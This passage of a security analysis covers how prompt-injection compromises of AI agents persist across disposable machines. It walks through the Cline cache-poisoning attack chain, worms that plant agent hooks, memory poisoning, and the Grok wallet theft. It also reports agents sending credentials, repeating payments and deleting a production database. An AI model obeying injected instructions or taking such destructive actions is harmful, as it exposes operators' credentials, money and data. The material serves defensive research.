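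Zhang and colleagues wanted to save memory. In one recorded run, an idle sandbox still held about 150 MB. Keeping the sandbox was faster than rebuilding it with a single workflow, but with 20 at once, idle sandboxes took up so much memory that this advantage disappeared. Durable machines are thus more attractive to a developer with one agent than to a company that runs many on the same hardware, although letting idle machines sleep, as Fly.io does, makes this less of a problem.

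TenonAgent would need different defaults to work as a defence. It normally keeps a sandbox when memory is plentiful, and it always keeps one that it may not be able to rebuild safely. An attacker's background process might count as a reason to keep the sandbox. A system designed for security would destroy the sandbox in doubtful cases and accept some lost work. It would also have to deal with the workspace, which TenonAgent preserves along with any malicious hook in it.

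Mackey's answer to the risks of a durable machine is checkpoints. His examples are accidents, such as a mistyped command that deletes a folder, and the user notices these because something stops working. A user who doesn't notice an attack has no reason to restore a checkpoint, and any checkpoint saved after the attack contains it too. Fly.io also uses disposable machines. It destroys SpriteDoc's machines after use because a troubleshooting session shouldn't leave anything behind, and it offers Sprites as either permanent or disposable on its product page, *Agents need their own computer*.

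Mackey argues that an agent on a durable machine can look after a program once it is in use. He wrote a program with Claude to manage his children's devices, and it had been running for a month on the Sprite where Claude edits it. He also describes Phoenix.new, a Fly.io service whose agent works on the same machine as the application it built. The agent can see the application's logs and starts to investigate when a user causes an error.

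That is convenient, but it recreates the conditions of the attack on SocialNet. An operator can keep most of the benefit by leaving the application on a durable machine and sending its logs to an agent on a disposable one. The agent then proposes changes for review. A poisoned log could still mislead the agent, but anything the agent installed on its own machine would disappear after the investigation, and the attacker's change would reach the application only if a reviewer approved it.

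## How much damage a shorter machine lifetime prevents

Whether disposable machines are worth the trouble depends on how much harm they prevent. A small model can show which factors matter most, but its inputs are guesses, so its results are only illustrative.

### A model of carry-over

Suppose an agent works through a long series of tasks, and *p* is the probability that an attacker newly compromises it during each task. If one task in 50 contains an attack and 5% of attacks succeed, *p* is 0.001. Carry-over, written *c*, is the probability that a compromise present in one task is still present in the next. It is 1 if the machine keeps everything and nobody cleans it, and 0 if the operator destroys the machine after each task and nothing else survives.

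A task is compromised if the attacker gets in during it or, failing that, if an earlier compromise carries over. The probability that task *n* is compromised is therefore

*x*(*n*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *x*(*n* − 1)

with *x*(0) = 0, because the agent starts clean. After many tasks this probability settles. Setting *x*(*n*) equal to *x*(*n* − 1) gives its long-run value:

*x* = *p* / (1 − *c*(1 − *p*))

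The table shows the results for *p* = 0.001.

| Carry-over | Average length of one compromise, in tasks | Long-run share of tasks compromised | Expected number in the first 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1% | 83 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 284 |
| 1 | No limit | 100% | 368 |

A compromise lasts 1/(1 − *c*) tasks on average. While compromises are rare, the share of compromised tasks is roughly *p* multiplied by that length. At a carry-over of 0.5, half of all compromises reach a second task but few get much further, so the total is only double the very low level seen with no carry-over. Small differences in carry-over matter far more when it is near 1. Reducing it from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents about 73 compromised tasks in the first 1,000, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0 prevents one.

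Operators usually choose a machine's lifetime rather than its carry-over. Suppose each machine handles a fixed number of tasks, stays compromised until its last task if it is compromised at all, and passes nothing on to its replacement. With *p* still at 0.001, the share of compromised tasks is 0.55% for a lifetime of 10 tasks, 4.9% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. As long as compromises are rare, halving the lifetime roughly halves the number of compromised tasks.

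The table assumes that every compromise has the same carry-over. This can be badly misleading, because a low average carry-over is harmless only if carry-over is low for every kind of compromise. Suppose destroying the machine removes 90% of new compromises, while the other 10% are in a memory file that nobody cleans. On average, a new compromise has a 10% chance of reaching the next task. At a carry-over of 0.1, the model predicts about one compromised task in the first 1,000. The expected number for this mixture is 49, because the compromises in the memory file never end.

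### What carry-over might be in practice

The nearest measurements concern text in files and memory. Gadgil and colleagues repeated one attack in a sequence of three sessions. Averaged over the three kinds of attack, the planted text was still in the files at the end in 50.0% of trials with GPT-5.2 and 96.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. If each session was equally likely to remove the text, the carry-over per session was about 0.79 for GPT-5.2 and 0.99 for Opus. In the model, these values give long-run shares of 0.5% and 8%.

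That calculation counts planted text in a file as a compromise even if the agent ignores it, and Opus followed the text in only 26.7% of the test sessions in these sequences. The attack's success rate is a better guide. Gadgil and colleagues measured this rate for the planted credit card rule. Between the first and third sessions, it fell from 100% to 90% with GPT-5.5 and from 40% to 20% with GPT-5.2. These declines imply a carry-over per session of about 0.95 and 0.71 respectively, though each rate comes from only ten trials. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also found that success rates remained high in several settings after five harmless interactions.

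*Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that malicious instructions can also survive when a system shortens its memory, summarises it or ranks entries by relevance. All of these experiments kept the agent's stored state between sessions, so they don't show how much a reset would help.

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) model memory poisoning when nothing ever removes a compromise. They calculate the probability that an agent has saved at least one poisoned entry after *N* interactions with outside content as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the formula for repeated injection attempts, and the carry-over model gives the same result when *c* is 1. Xu, Dai and Zhang warn that the formula does not estimate real risk, because it leaves out detection and deletion. In the carry-over model, checking what an agent saves lowers *p*, and deleting entries later lowers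 *c*.

### Immediate and continuing harm

Counting compromised tasks is a fair measure of harm only if each one does about the same damage. Some damage happens at once, as when an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger. Other damage grows for as long as the attacker has access. The total harm from one compromise is

*H* = *D* + *r* · *T*

where *D* is the immediate damage, *r* is the further damage per hour and *T* is the number of hours for which the attacker keeps access.

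A shorter machine lifetime can reduce *T* but does little about *D*. Suppose the main danger is the theft of a particular database, which can happen only once. At *p* = 0.001, the probability of at least one compromise in 1,000 tasks is 63%, whether the machine lasts for one task or for all of them. If the theft does as much damage as 1,000 tasks of continuing access, the expected total damage falls by 37%, from about 1,000 units on a durable machine to 633 on disposable ones, although the number of compromised tasks falls by more than 99%.

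*T* lasts as long as the longest-lived thing the attacker holds, which is not always the machine. For example, suppose a machine exists for ten minutes and receives a token that gives access to customer records for a day. Two minutes after the machine starts, an injected instruction leads the agent to send the token to the attacker. The platform destroys the machine on schedule, but the attacker uses the token from another computer until it expires. At 100 records an hour, the attacker takes about 2,400 records, only 13 of them while the machine exists.

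Reducing the machine's lifetime to five minutes would not protect any of these records. If the token also expired after ten minutes, the attacker would get only the 13 records. Destroying the machine still helps somewhat in this example, because an attacker on a durable machine could collect each day's new token and keep access for months.

### Earlier research on periodic restoration

Security researchers studied the same idea for ordinary servers long before AI agents existed. In self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, operators assume that some attacks will succeed and limit how long each one can last. *Self-cleansing system* (Huang and Sood, 2009), a patent, describes a design with at least two copies of a server, one active while another waits, and a separate mechanism that decides when to switch them. The system takes the exposed copy offline and restores it from a clean image, whether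 or not anyone has noticed an intrusion. As with disposable agent machines, data that must survive has to be stored elsewhere.

Sood explained how frequent restoration limits theft in *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server secrurity* (2008), an article that his university supplied. Detection systems can pick up sudden increases in the data leaving a server, so thieves copy data slowly. Each restoration interrupts them, so they must either speed up, which makes them easier to detect, or steal less per cycle. The same argument applies to an AI agent's machine only if the thief has to use that machine, so it fails for a stolen token. It is also weaker if the thief can easily get back in after each restoration.

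Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* combines periodic restoration with voting. Several computers, called replicas, run the same service, and a client accepts an answer only when enough of them agree on it. With four replicas, the service gives correct answers even if an attacker controls one. Without recovery, an attacker could take over replicas one at a time until too few uncompromised ones remained. The system therefore restores each replica regularly, without waiting for an alarm, because a compromised replica may appear to work normally. A timer starts each restoration, and the attacker cannot change it remotely.

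The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas fail within one "window of vulnerability". The length of this window is

*T*ᵥ = 2*T*ₖ + *T*ᵣ

where *T*ᵣ is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery, and *T*ₖ is the longest time between changes of the keys that replicas use to authenticate messages. Restoring the computers quickly would be of limited use if old keys continued to work, as with the day-long token. Castro and Liskov suggested changing keys about every minute, and achieved windows of 2 to 10 minutes with little effect on the speed of the service.

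Their guarantee doesn't transfer directly to an AI agent. A recovering replica checks its data against the other replicas, which works because they all start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. There is often no independent copy of an agent's memory to check it against, and two runs of a model on the same task may produce different notes. The calculation of exposure is still useful for agents, but it has to include credentials as well as machines.

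Frequent restoration also takes time and computing power. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) treats the choice of when to restore a server as a machine replacement problem, a standard problem in operations research. In that problem, a factory owner weighs the price of a new machine against the losses from running a faulty one. For an agent, the carry-over model suggests that the first reductions in a very long lifetime prevent the most harm, and that further reductions prevent less while requiring more rebuilds.

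### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats tasks as independent, but an agent may read the same poisoned source in every task, exposing each new machine to the same attack. This can reduce the benefit of short lifetimes even if *p* doesn't change. In an extreme case, the attack has a 0.1% chance of working in all 1,000 tasks and otherwise works in none. The expected number of compromised tasks is then one on either kind of machine, whereas with independent tasks it is 368 on a long-lived machine and one on short-lived machines.

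Castro and Liskov had a similar concern that adding replicas gives little protection if the same flaw affects all of them. They suggested using different operating systems, or even producing an altered version of the software at each recovery. Agent platforms usually start every machine from the same image and may use the same model throughout, so a prompt that works once has a good chance of working again.

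Some tasks would cause more harm than others if compromised, but if those tasks are scattered at random, a shorter machine lifetime is expected to protect them in the same proportion as any others. Suppose ten of the first 1,000 tasks handle payments. The attacker can expect to reach 3.7 of them at a carry-over of 1 and 0.01 at a carry-over of 0, the same ratio as for tasks in general. The comparison changes if the most valuable tasks are also the most exposed. An agent that pays invoices from strangers may meet the attack and handle the money in the same task, in which case a fresh machine offers no protection.

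The least realistic assumption is that the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who knows that a machine lasts for ten minutes can automate the theft to finish in time, turning continuing harm into immediate harm. The attacker can also try more often. Compromising 368 of 1,000 tasks with no carry-over would require raising *p* from 0.001 to 0.368. That is hard for an attacker who plants a web page and hopes the agent finds it, but easier for one who can write to a log that the agent reads in every task, given how often such attacks succeeded against older models.

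An attacker may also choose a target that the operator doesn't rebuild. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) studied agents that carry out simulated attacks for security testing. Only a few of these systems require or recommend a new container for each operation, and in those an attacker who wants to stay has to reach something outside the container. "Hard persistence" means changing the application's code or configuration, or planting code on the host or on the component that coordinates the agents. "Soft persistence" means poisoning memory or skills, which is less reliable because the model may not act on them. Short lifetimes can therefore make an attacker's access less reliable without ending it. But an operator who measures only the disposable machine will underestimate how much of the compromise carries over.

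### The missing experiment

Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled comparison of the same agent facing the same attacks on persistent and ephemeral machines. Recovery in general has received little attention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, classed only 2 of 452 safeguards in the literature as recovery measures. It also identified 660 pairs of an attack and a safeguard meant to counter it, and found that nobody had evaluated 57.9% of them.

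Existing benchmarks have most of the parts needed to measure how much a reset helps. Xie and colleagues start each case in a fresh sandbox but keep its state for the second session. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in containers, resets the environment after each single task but preserves it throughout tests that span several sessions. Its resets are meant to keep one test from contaminating another, not to measure the benefit of resetting.

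Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* by testing restoration. They saved a copy of an agent's files where the agent could not alter it, corrupted the originals and restored them from the copy. This undid every corruption they tested. But they already knew which copy was clean, and they did not follow the agent through a long series of later tasks.

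A direct test would run the same tasks and attacks on three groups of agents. The first group would keep everything from earlier tasks, the second would get new machines but reconnect to the old memory and project files, and the third would start with nothing. Researchers would count compromised tasks and legitimate work completed in each group. The second group would be the most informative, because many commercial services work this way and its carry-over could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues list the lifetime of poisoned state as future work.

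## What survives when the machine is destroyed

A platform that destroys a machine after each task must still supply the next one with an image and the project's files, and often with a store of downloaded packages and the agent's memory. Any of these can carry an attacker's change to the new machine. The table lists these main routes, as well as stolen credentials and the poisoned source itself, which don't depend on what the platform supplies.

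| What survives | How it causes harm again | Rule that closes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Shared build cache | A later job restores files that an earlier job saved | Separate caches by trust level, and use none for releases |
| Altered image | Every new machine starts from it | Build images only from reviewed sources |
| Snapshot | The platform restores a saved disk, and sometimes memory | Take snapshots before the agent reads outside content |
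| Warm machine | The platform gives a used machine another task | Never reuse a machine between tasks |
| Mounted workspace | The new machine connects to the same folder | Share inputs read-only and give each task its own output folder |
| Repository | The new machine downloads the project and its hooks | Review agent configuration as executable code |
| External memory | The harness loads the saved text | Keep separate stores for different users and trust levels |
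| Stolen credential | The attacker uses it from another computer | Keep lifetimes short and test that revocation worked |
| Poisoned source | The next agent reads it again | Remove or filter it before another agent reads it |

### How an issue title could reach Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose code is on GitHub. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines called runners. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow to triage issues, the bug reports and requests that users post. Whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, the workflow started Claude Code with the issue's title in the prompt. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands.

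According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the case, the agent could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The security researcher Adnan Khan found only one secret that the agent could reach directly, the API key it used to access Claude. The credentials for publishing Cline belonged to another workflow, which released a test version every night.

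Both workflows shared a cache, where jobs save files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs can start faster. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) described how an attacker could use this cache to get from one workflow to the other.

1. **Injection.** The attacker opens an issue whose title claims that the agent has to install a helper tool before it continues. The agent installs it, and the tool's installation script runs the attacker's code on the runner.
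2. **Eviction.** A job can't overwrite a saved cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. The attacker's code fills the cache with junk until the genuine entries disappear.
3. **Replacement.** The code saves poisoned entries under the names that the nightly release looks for. GitHub then discards the runner.
4. **Restoration.** At about 2 am UTC the nightly release starts on a clean runner and restores a poisoned entry. The entry alters a standard step of the job, and this step runs the attacker's code.
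5. **Theft.** The code copies the credentials for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute extensions for code editors.

One run of the triage workflow was enough for the first three steps. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted excess entries only once every 24 hours, which made the attack much harder.

The nightly workflow was meant to reuse saved packages only if the project's list of dependencies matched exactly. To check this, it looked for a cache entry with a hash of the list in its name, but it did not check the files inside. Since the list was public, an attacker could work out the name and save anything under it.

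In *Clinejection*, a short summary of Khan's article, Willison (2026) says that both workflows used the same name for their saved packages. Khan and Rizwan say the attack didn't require the triage workflow to use caching, because any workflow could read and write the cache. Turning caching off in the triage workflow would therefore not have prevented the attack.

The nightly credentials could also publish full releases, because the two marketplaces tied each credential to the publisher, not to one extension. npm tied its credential to a package that the nightly and full releases shared.

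### From the report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it more than five weeks later. By then somebody else had found the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue with an injection in its title.

| Date | Event |
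|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email, and follows up three times by 7 February |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens the issue that Bargury recovered, then closes and renames it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release fails repeatedly, with signs typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published |
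| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline removes the triage workflow and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan alerts Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | Somebody uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |
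| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 am | Cline publishes version 2.4.0, marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revokes the old token |

The revocation failed because Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there. On 11 February they audited past releases and found nothing wrong. That result was correct, but such an audit can't show whether an attacker still holds a credential.

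Apart from the version number, the only change in Cline 2.3.0 was a command that also installed OpenClaw. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate program that poses no security risk. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, is more concerned, because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and uses a background service that would keep running after the user removed Cline. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells tools that detect such releases. Nobody has reported that the attacker used any of these copies of OpenClaw.

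### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key. The agent ran the planted installation in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) quotes his later statement that he did not test on Cline's own repository. He worked out the rest of the attack from Cline's public configuration, and had used the same cache technique successfully when reporting flaws in other projects.

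Cline has confirmed only part of the attack chain. Somebody used a working npm token to publish one unauthorised version. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the token through the triage workflow, but does not say that Cline's records show this happened. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

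The circumstantial evidence is strong. The recovered issue's title closely resembles those Khan had used on his test copy, which was public at the time, and the nightly failures began three days after the issue appeared. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to the same unknown account "with HIGH confidence". He thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, partly because it had tried a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic. But he could not recover the script the planted package would have downloaded.

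If Bargury is right, the token still worked 20 days after the issue appeared. In any case, the token must have been stolen before the release, which came eight days after the triage workflow was removed. Discarding the runner did not affect the poisoned cache or the stolen token.

Likhith puts the number of downloads of the unauthorised version at about 4,000. News reports often describe this as 4,000 developers, but automated build systems, security scanners and repeat installations also add to download counts, so the number of people who had OpenClaw installed can't be determined from this figure. Rizwan gives no number. The AI Incident Database cites an estimate of 90,000 downloads of Cline from npm each week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly what ordinary traffic would produce. Accounts of the case also mention five million installations, but that figure is for Cline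 in general, and this release could not have reached most of them. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the actual impact as limited and the potential impact as severe.

### Closing the cache path

Cline removed the triage workflow and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Either change would have broken the attack chain, but the second also protects releases if an attacker gets into another workflow. Cline also now tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

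Cline also publishes to npm only with a short-lived credential issued for each run of the release workflow. Rizwan presents this as a fix, but Likhith reports that earlier versions had already been published this way. Both can be right if the old token had remained valid, because short-lived credentials help little until the operator revokes the long-lived ones.

Short-lived credentials are also not enough if the release workflow still reads a poisoned cache. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. TanStack's release workflow used short-lived credentials (Rapid7, 2026), but the attacker poisoned its cache and took a credential from the runner's memory while the job was running. A language model is only one of several ways into a shared cache. Instead of using prompt injection, this attack began with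 a proposed code change from an outsider's copy of the repository, as SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026) describes.

GitHub then changed its service for all users. Since June, workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main shared cache (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). They can still read from it, so they keep most of the speed benefit. The rule should cover a workflow like Cline's, since anyone can open an issue and GitHub does not list new issues among the triggers that keep write access.

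The rule depends on who triggers a workflow, not on whose text it reads. Scheduled workflows keep full access to the cache. If Cline had triaged its issues once a night instead of as they arrived, the agent would have read the same titles and could still have poisoned the cache. Operators have to close this gap separately, for example with the newer setting GitHub describes, which limits each workflow or job to the cache access it needs.

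GitHub (2026) also announced that version 12 of npm would stop running installation scripts by default, and would no longer install packages directly from code repositories unless the user allows it. The planted command in Cline's issue relied on both features, and the unauthorised release relied on installation scripts. The changes make the known attack harder, but an agent with a shell could still download and run a program in other ways.

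### Repositories that infect clean machines

An attacker who can write to a project's repository can persist without a cache, because each new machine downloads the project and a hook in the project's settings can run when a session starts. Two related worms (malicious programs that copy themselves) used this method in 2026. They entered through compromised packages and accounts, not prompt injection, but an injected agent that can change a repository could plant similar files.

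On 19 May, an attacker spread Mini Shai-Hulud by using a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* (Carlsen-Phelan, 2026). When a developer installed one, it searched for passwords and keys, then added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings and a similar startup task for VS Code. It added the same entries to other projects it found on the computer. Removing the package would have left these entries in place. Carlsen-Phelan, whose employer Sonar sells tools for checking code, calls this the first such attack outside the laboratory to persist through coding agents.

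The worm's creators later released its code, and Miasma grew out of it, as TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports. Miasma used stolen GitHub credentials to commit its files directly to repositories. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes how it spread through a later variant called Hades:

1. A developer installs a poisoned package or opens an infected project.
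2. The worm steals credentials, including any GitHub token on the machine.
3. It lists every repository that the token can change.
4. It commits hooks and other startup files to those repositories.
5. Another developer downloads one of them and opens it in a coding agent, and the worm runs again.

Removing the original package from npm does not stop this cycle. Replacing an infected computer does not stop it either, because the new one downloads the same hooks. Fogel considers automated build machines the worst case, because operators routinely turn off the confirmation step for trusting a project. On a developer's own computer this step may still appear, but people tend to trust their employer's repositories.

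One victim was Florescu, a developer in Bucharest who maintains several open-source projects. The worm committed the same six files to five of his repositories within 49 seconds. Five of the files existed only to start the sixth, a program, through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code or npm. The Claude Code and Gemini files were hooks. The Cursor file was a rule telling the agent to run the program to prepare the project. In that case the worm did rely on a model following planted text, but only after it had entered the repository.

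The number of infected repositories is uncertain. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack affected 73 of Microsoft's repositories and that GitHub disabled access to them. Some of these may not have contained the worm, since Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated. The evidence is more direct for one of them, durabletask. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found the same commit pattern in more than 120 repositories, including this one. The attacker had used a contributor's stolen token and backdated the commit to 2020 so that it would attract less attention.

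The same project's software package had already been compromised in May. OpenSourceMalware believes the June attack was a second compromise of durabletask, and TechRadar suggests the attacker still had the same credentials. If so, the earlier clean-up dealt with the malicious packages but left the attacker's access in place.

On 11 June, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* counted 123 repositories, belonging to 56 accounts, that were still online with the live program. Most of the repositories that had been cleaned belonged to organisations with a security team. A volunteer's project may therefore remain a source of infection long after companies have cleaned their own.

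Fogel's main advice is to treat committed agent configuration files as executable code from an untrusted source and to review them before opening the project in any agent. A company can enforce this by requiring a second person to approve changes to those files. It can also give each agent a token that can change only the repository it is working on, so that an infected machine could damage that project but not spread the worm to the company's others.

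Some versions of the worm also make it risky to revoke stolen credentials at once, which is the usual advice. They leave a program on the computer that deletes the user's home folder if GitHub starts rejecting the stolen token. Fogel advises disconnecting the computer and removing this program before revoking the token. If the machine is disposable, the operator can destroy it, and the program with it, before revoking the token.

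### Altered images and snapshots

A malicious package can get into an image during an ordinary build. In July Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers had put Miasma code into packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Many other tools depend on one of these packages, so a team could have included it in an image without choosing it. The code ran when a program loaded the package, not during installation, so turning off installation scripts would not have stopped it, and a build could finish without any sign of trouble. Every machine made from the resulting image would carry the package, even after npm had removed it from its registry.

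A poisoned package can survive a new build because build programs such as Docker save the result of each step and reuse it if the instructions haven't changed. The build may skip the step that installed the package and copy its saved result into the new image. After an incident, the operator should therefore rebuild the image without these saved results, using package versions known to predate the attack.

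The simplest precaution is to wait before adopting new versions. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now holds back ordinary updates until a release is at least three days old. The unauthorised version of Cline was available for eight hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided it. The delay gives little protection against a malicious version that nobody notices within three days, and Dependabot exempts security updates because delaying them carries its own risk.

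A snapshot taken after a poisoned session does the most harm when the platform saves a new snapshot at the end of every task and starts the next task from it. Each task runs on a new machine, but any change the attacker makes to the disk carries over to all later tasks, as it would on a server that runs for months. If the snapshot also includes working memory, even background processes resume in the next task.

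Starting every task from a snapshot taken before the agent began work, as Codex does, avoids this. Operators should also delete any snapshot that might have been taken after an attack, since a colleague may restore it months later without knowing why it was out of use.

### Machines kept warm

Starting a machine takes time, so a platform may keep one ready after a task ends and give it the next task. Engineers call such a machine warm. The customer may not know that separate tasks ran on the same machine.

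Serverless functions had this problem before AI agents did. These are small programs that a cloud provider runs on request, so customers don't manage servers. Services such as Amazon's Lambda often keep the environment after a call and reuse it if another call arrives soon, so files in the temporary folder can still be there. Security researchers showed in the 2010s that an attacker who broke into a function could leave files for later calls, although developers tended to think of each call as a fresh start.

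How often calls share an environment depends on traffic. The provider removes idle environments, so most calls get a new one when calls are rare, but many share one when calls come close together. Someone who tests on a quiet day may therefore wrongly conclude that machines are disposable. If a busy platform reuses an uncleaned machine after nine tasks out of ten, the carry-over for changes on that machine is 0.9, and a compromise lasts ten tasks on average.

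Deleting the temporary folder between tasks does not reliably remove a compromise, because the attacker may have left a program running or changed a file somewhere else. A platform can get most of the speed of reusing machines by keeping unused ones ready and destroying each after its first task. Fly.io's pool of ready Sprites shows that keeping unused machines ready is practical.

### Workspaces and external memory

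A mounted workspace gives an agent access to a project or a set of office documents without copying all the files. If the agent can write to the whole folder, it can leave an altered script or instruction file for the next agent.

The platform can instead divide the folder by purpose. It gives the agent read-only access to the original documents and an empty folder for the results. Settings and instruction files stay outside both. When the task ends, the results go to the user and not automatically to the next agent. This works well for a report or a spreadsheet, but a long programming project needs to build on earlier results, so somebody has to decide which ones to accept.

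External memory is harder to divide because its purpose is to carry information between sessions. Separate stores at least limit who can affect whom. An agent that answers strangers' messages should not write to the memory of an agent that handles payments, just as a workflow that strangers can trigger should not write to the cache of a release workflow. An operator can also check entries before the agent saves them.

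### A fresh machine and the same poisoned source

The attack can also start over. On SocialNet, the planted sentence would still have been in the web server's log after a rebuild, and the next alert would have started a clean agent that fetched it.

In the model, a source like this affects the probability of a new compromise, not carry-over. Suppose the site keeps its logs for 30 days and the agent investigates ten alerts a day, reading the whole log each time. The agent could then read the planted line up to 300 times, and each reading could compromise it. Disposable machines would limit each successful compromise to one task, but would not reduce the number of readings.

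Automatic retries can add to that number. Many platforms treat a crashed or stalled task as a technical fault, discard the machine and repeat the task on a new one. An attacker's text could cause the crash, perhaps because the agent tried to follow it and failed. GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 3.77%. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attack would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once over the first attempt and three retries.

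The attacker who targeted Cline could retry the injection on a clean runner by opening another issue. Bargury found that the unknown account kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January.

An operator who discovers a poisoned source should stop new tasks from reading it before replacing the machine. For a log, this can mean hiding the affected lines from agents while keeping the original for investigators. A filter such as the one Pasquini and colleagues built does this in advance for every field that outsiders can fill. Web pages and public bug reports are harder to block because the attacker can post the text again elsewhere. If the agent has to keep reading such sources, the operator can't prevent repeated attempts and has to limit what each one can achieve.

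## What an attacker can do within one session

A disposable machine limits how long an attacker can stay, but many attacks take less than a minute. An email, a payment or a command to a production system takes effect on other computers, so destroying the machine that sent it does not reverse the effect. In the harm model, this is the immediate damage, which a shorter machine lifetime does little to reduce.

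### What it takes to undo an action

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an operator can restore exactly what an agent changed only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever makes the repair already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Sending a file or an email to an outsider therefore can't be undone, because a backup restores the sender's copy but doesn't remove the recipient's.

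Stolen money can be recovered, but usually only if someone else cooperates. In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the injected text, written in Morse code, led Grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr, a service whose agent makes such payments. Bankr then sent the attacker tokens worth about $174,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. About 80% of the funds were later returned. A group representing the token's holders says the attacker offered to return them only after they had obtained his personal details.

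Whether a change to a production system can be undone depends on what data that system keeps. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes an accident in which a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS, along with its backups, through the API of its hosting provider, Railway. No attacker was involved. Railway let users reverse a deletion made on its website for 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's account, says the provider has since recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the API. Such a delay works regardless of what happens to the agent's machine.

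Restoring the agent can repeat the harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it has no record of having paid and pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number each time. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. A platform that automatically retries crashed tasks on fresh machines could have the same problem unless it records completed payments elsewhere.

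### A theft that takes seconds

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted a prompt from an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something. The prompt told Claude to encode the contents of the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys and send them. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Reading, encoding and sending one small file takes seconds, so a machine that lasted only ten minutes would not have prevented this.

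| Step | What could stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The employee pastes the prompt | Suspicion on the employee's part | The email looks like normal work |
| The agent reads the key file | A rule that hides the folder, or keeping the keys off the machine | The task may need access to the same keys |
| The agent encodes the keys | Little, because encoding is a routine operation | The encoded keys may also get past a scanner that looks for familiar key formats |
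| The agent sends the result | Egress control, a rule outside the model that limits where the machine can send data | The attacker may find a route through an approved address |
| The attacker uses the keys | Narrow permissions and early expiry | The attacker may act before the keys expire |

Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack. Its defences in the model check for actions that the user didn't ask for, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A permission prompt would probably not have helped, since it would have gone to the employee who trusted the email. The success rate of 24 out of 25 is for one prompt that an employee had already accepted, so it doesn't measure how often such phishing would work.

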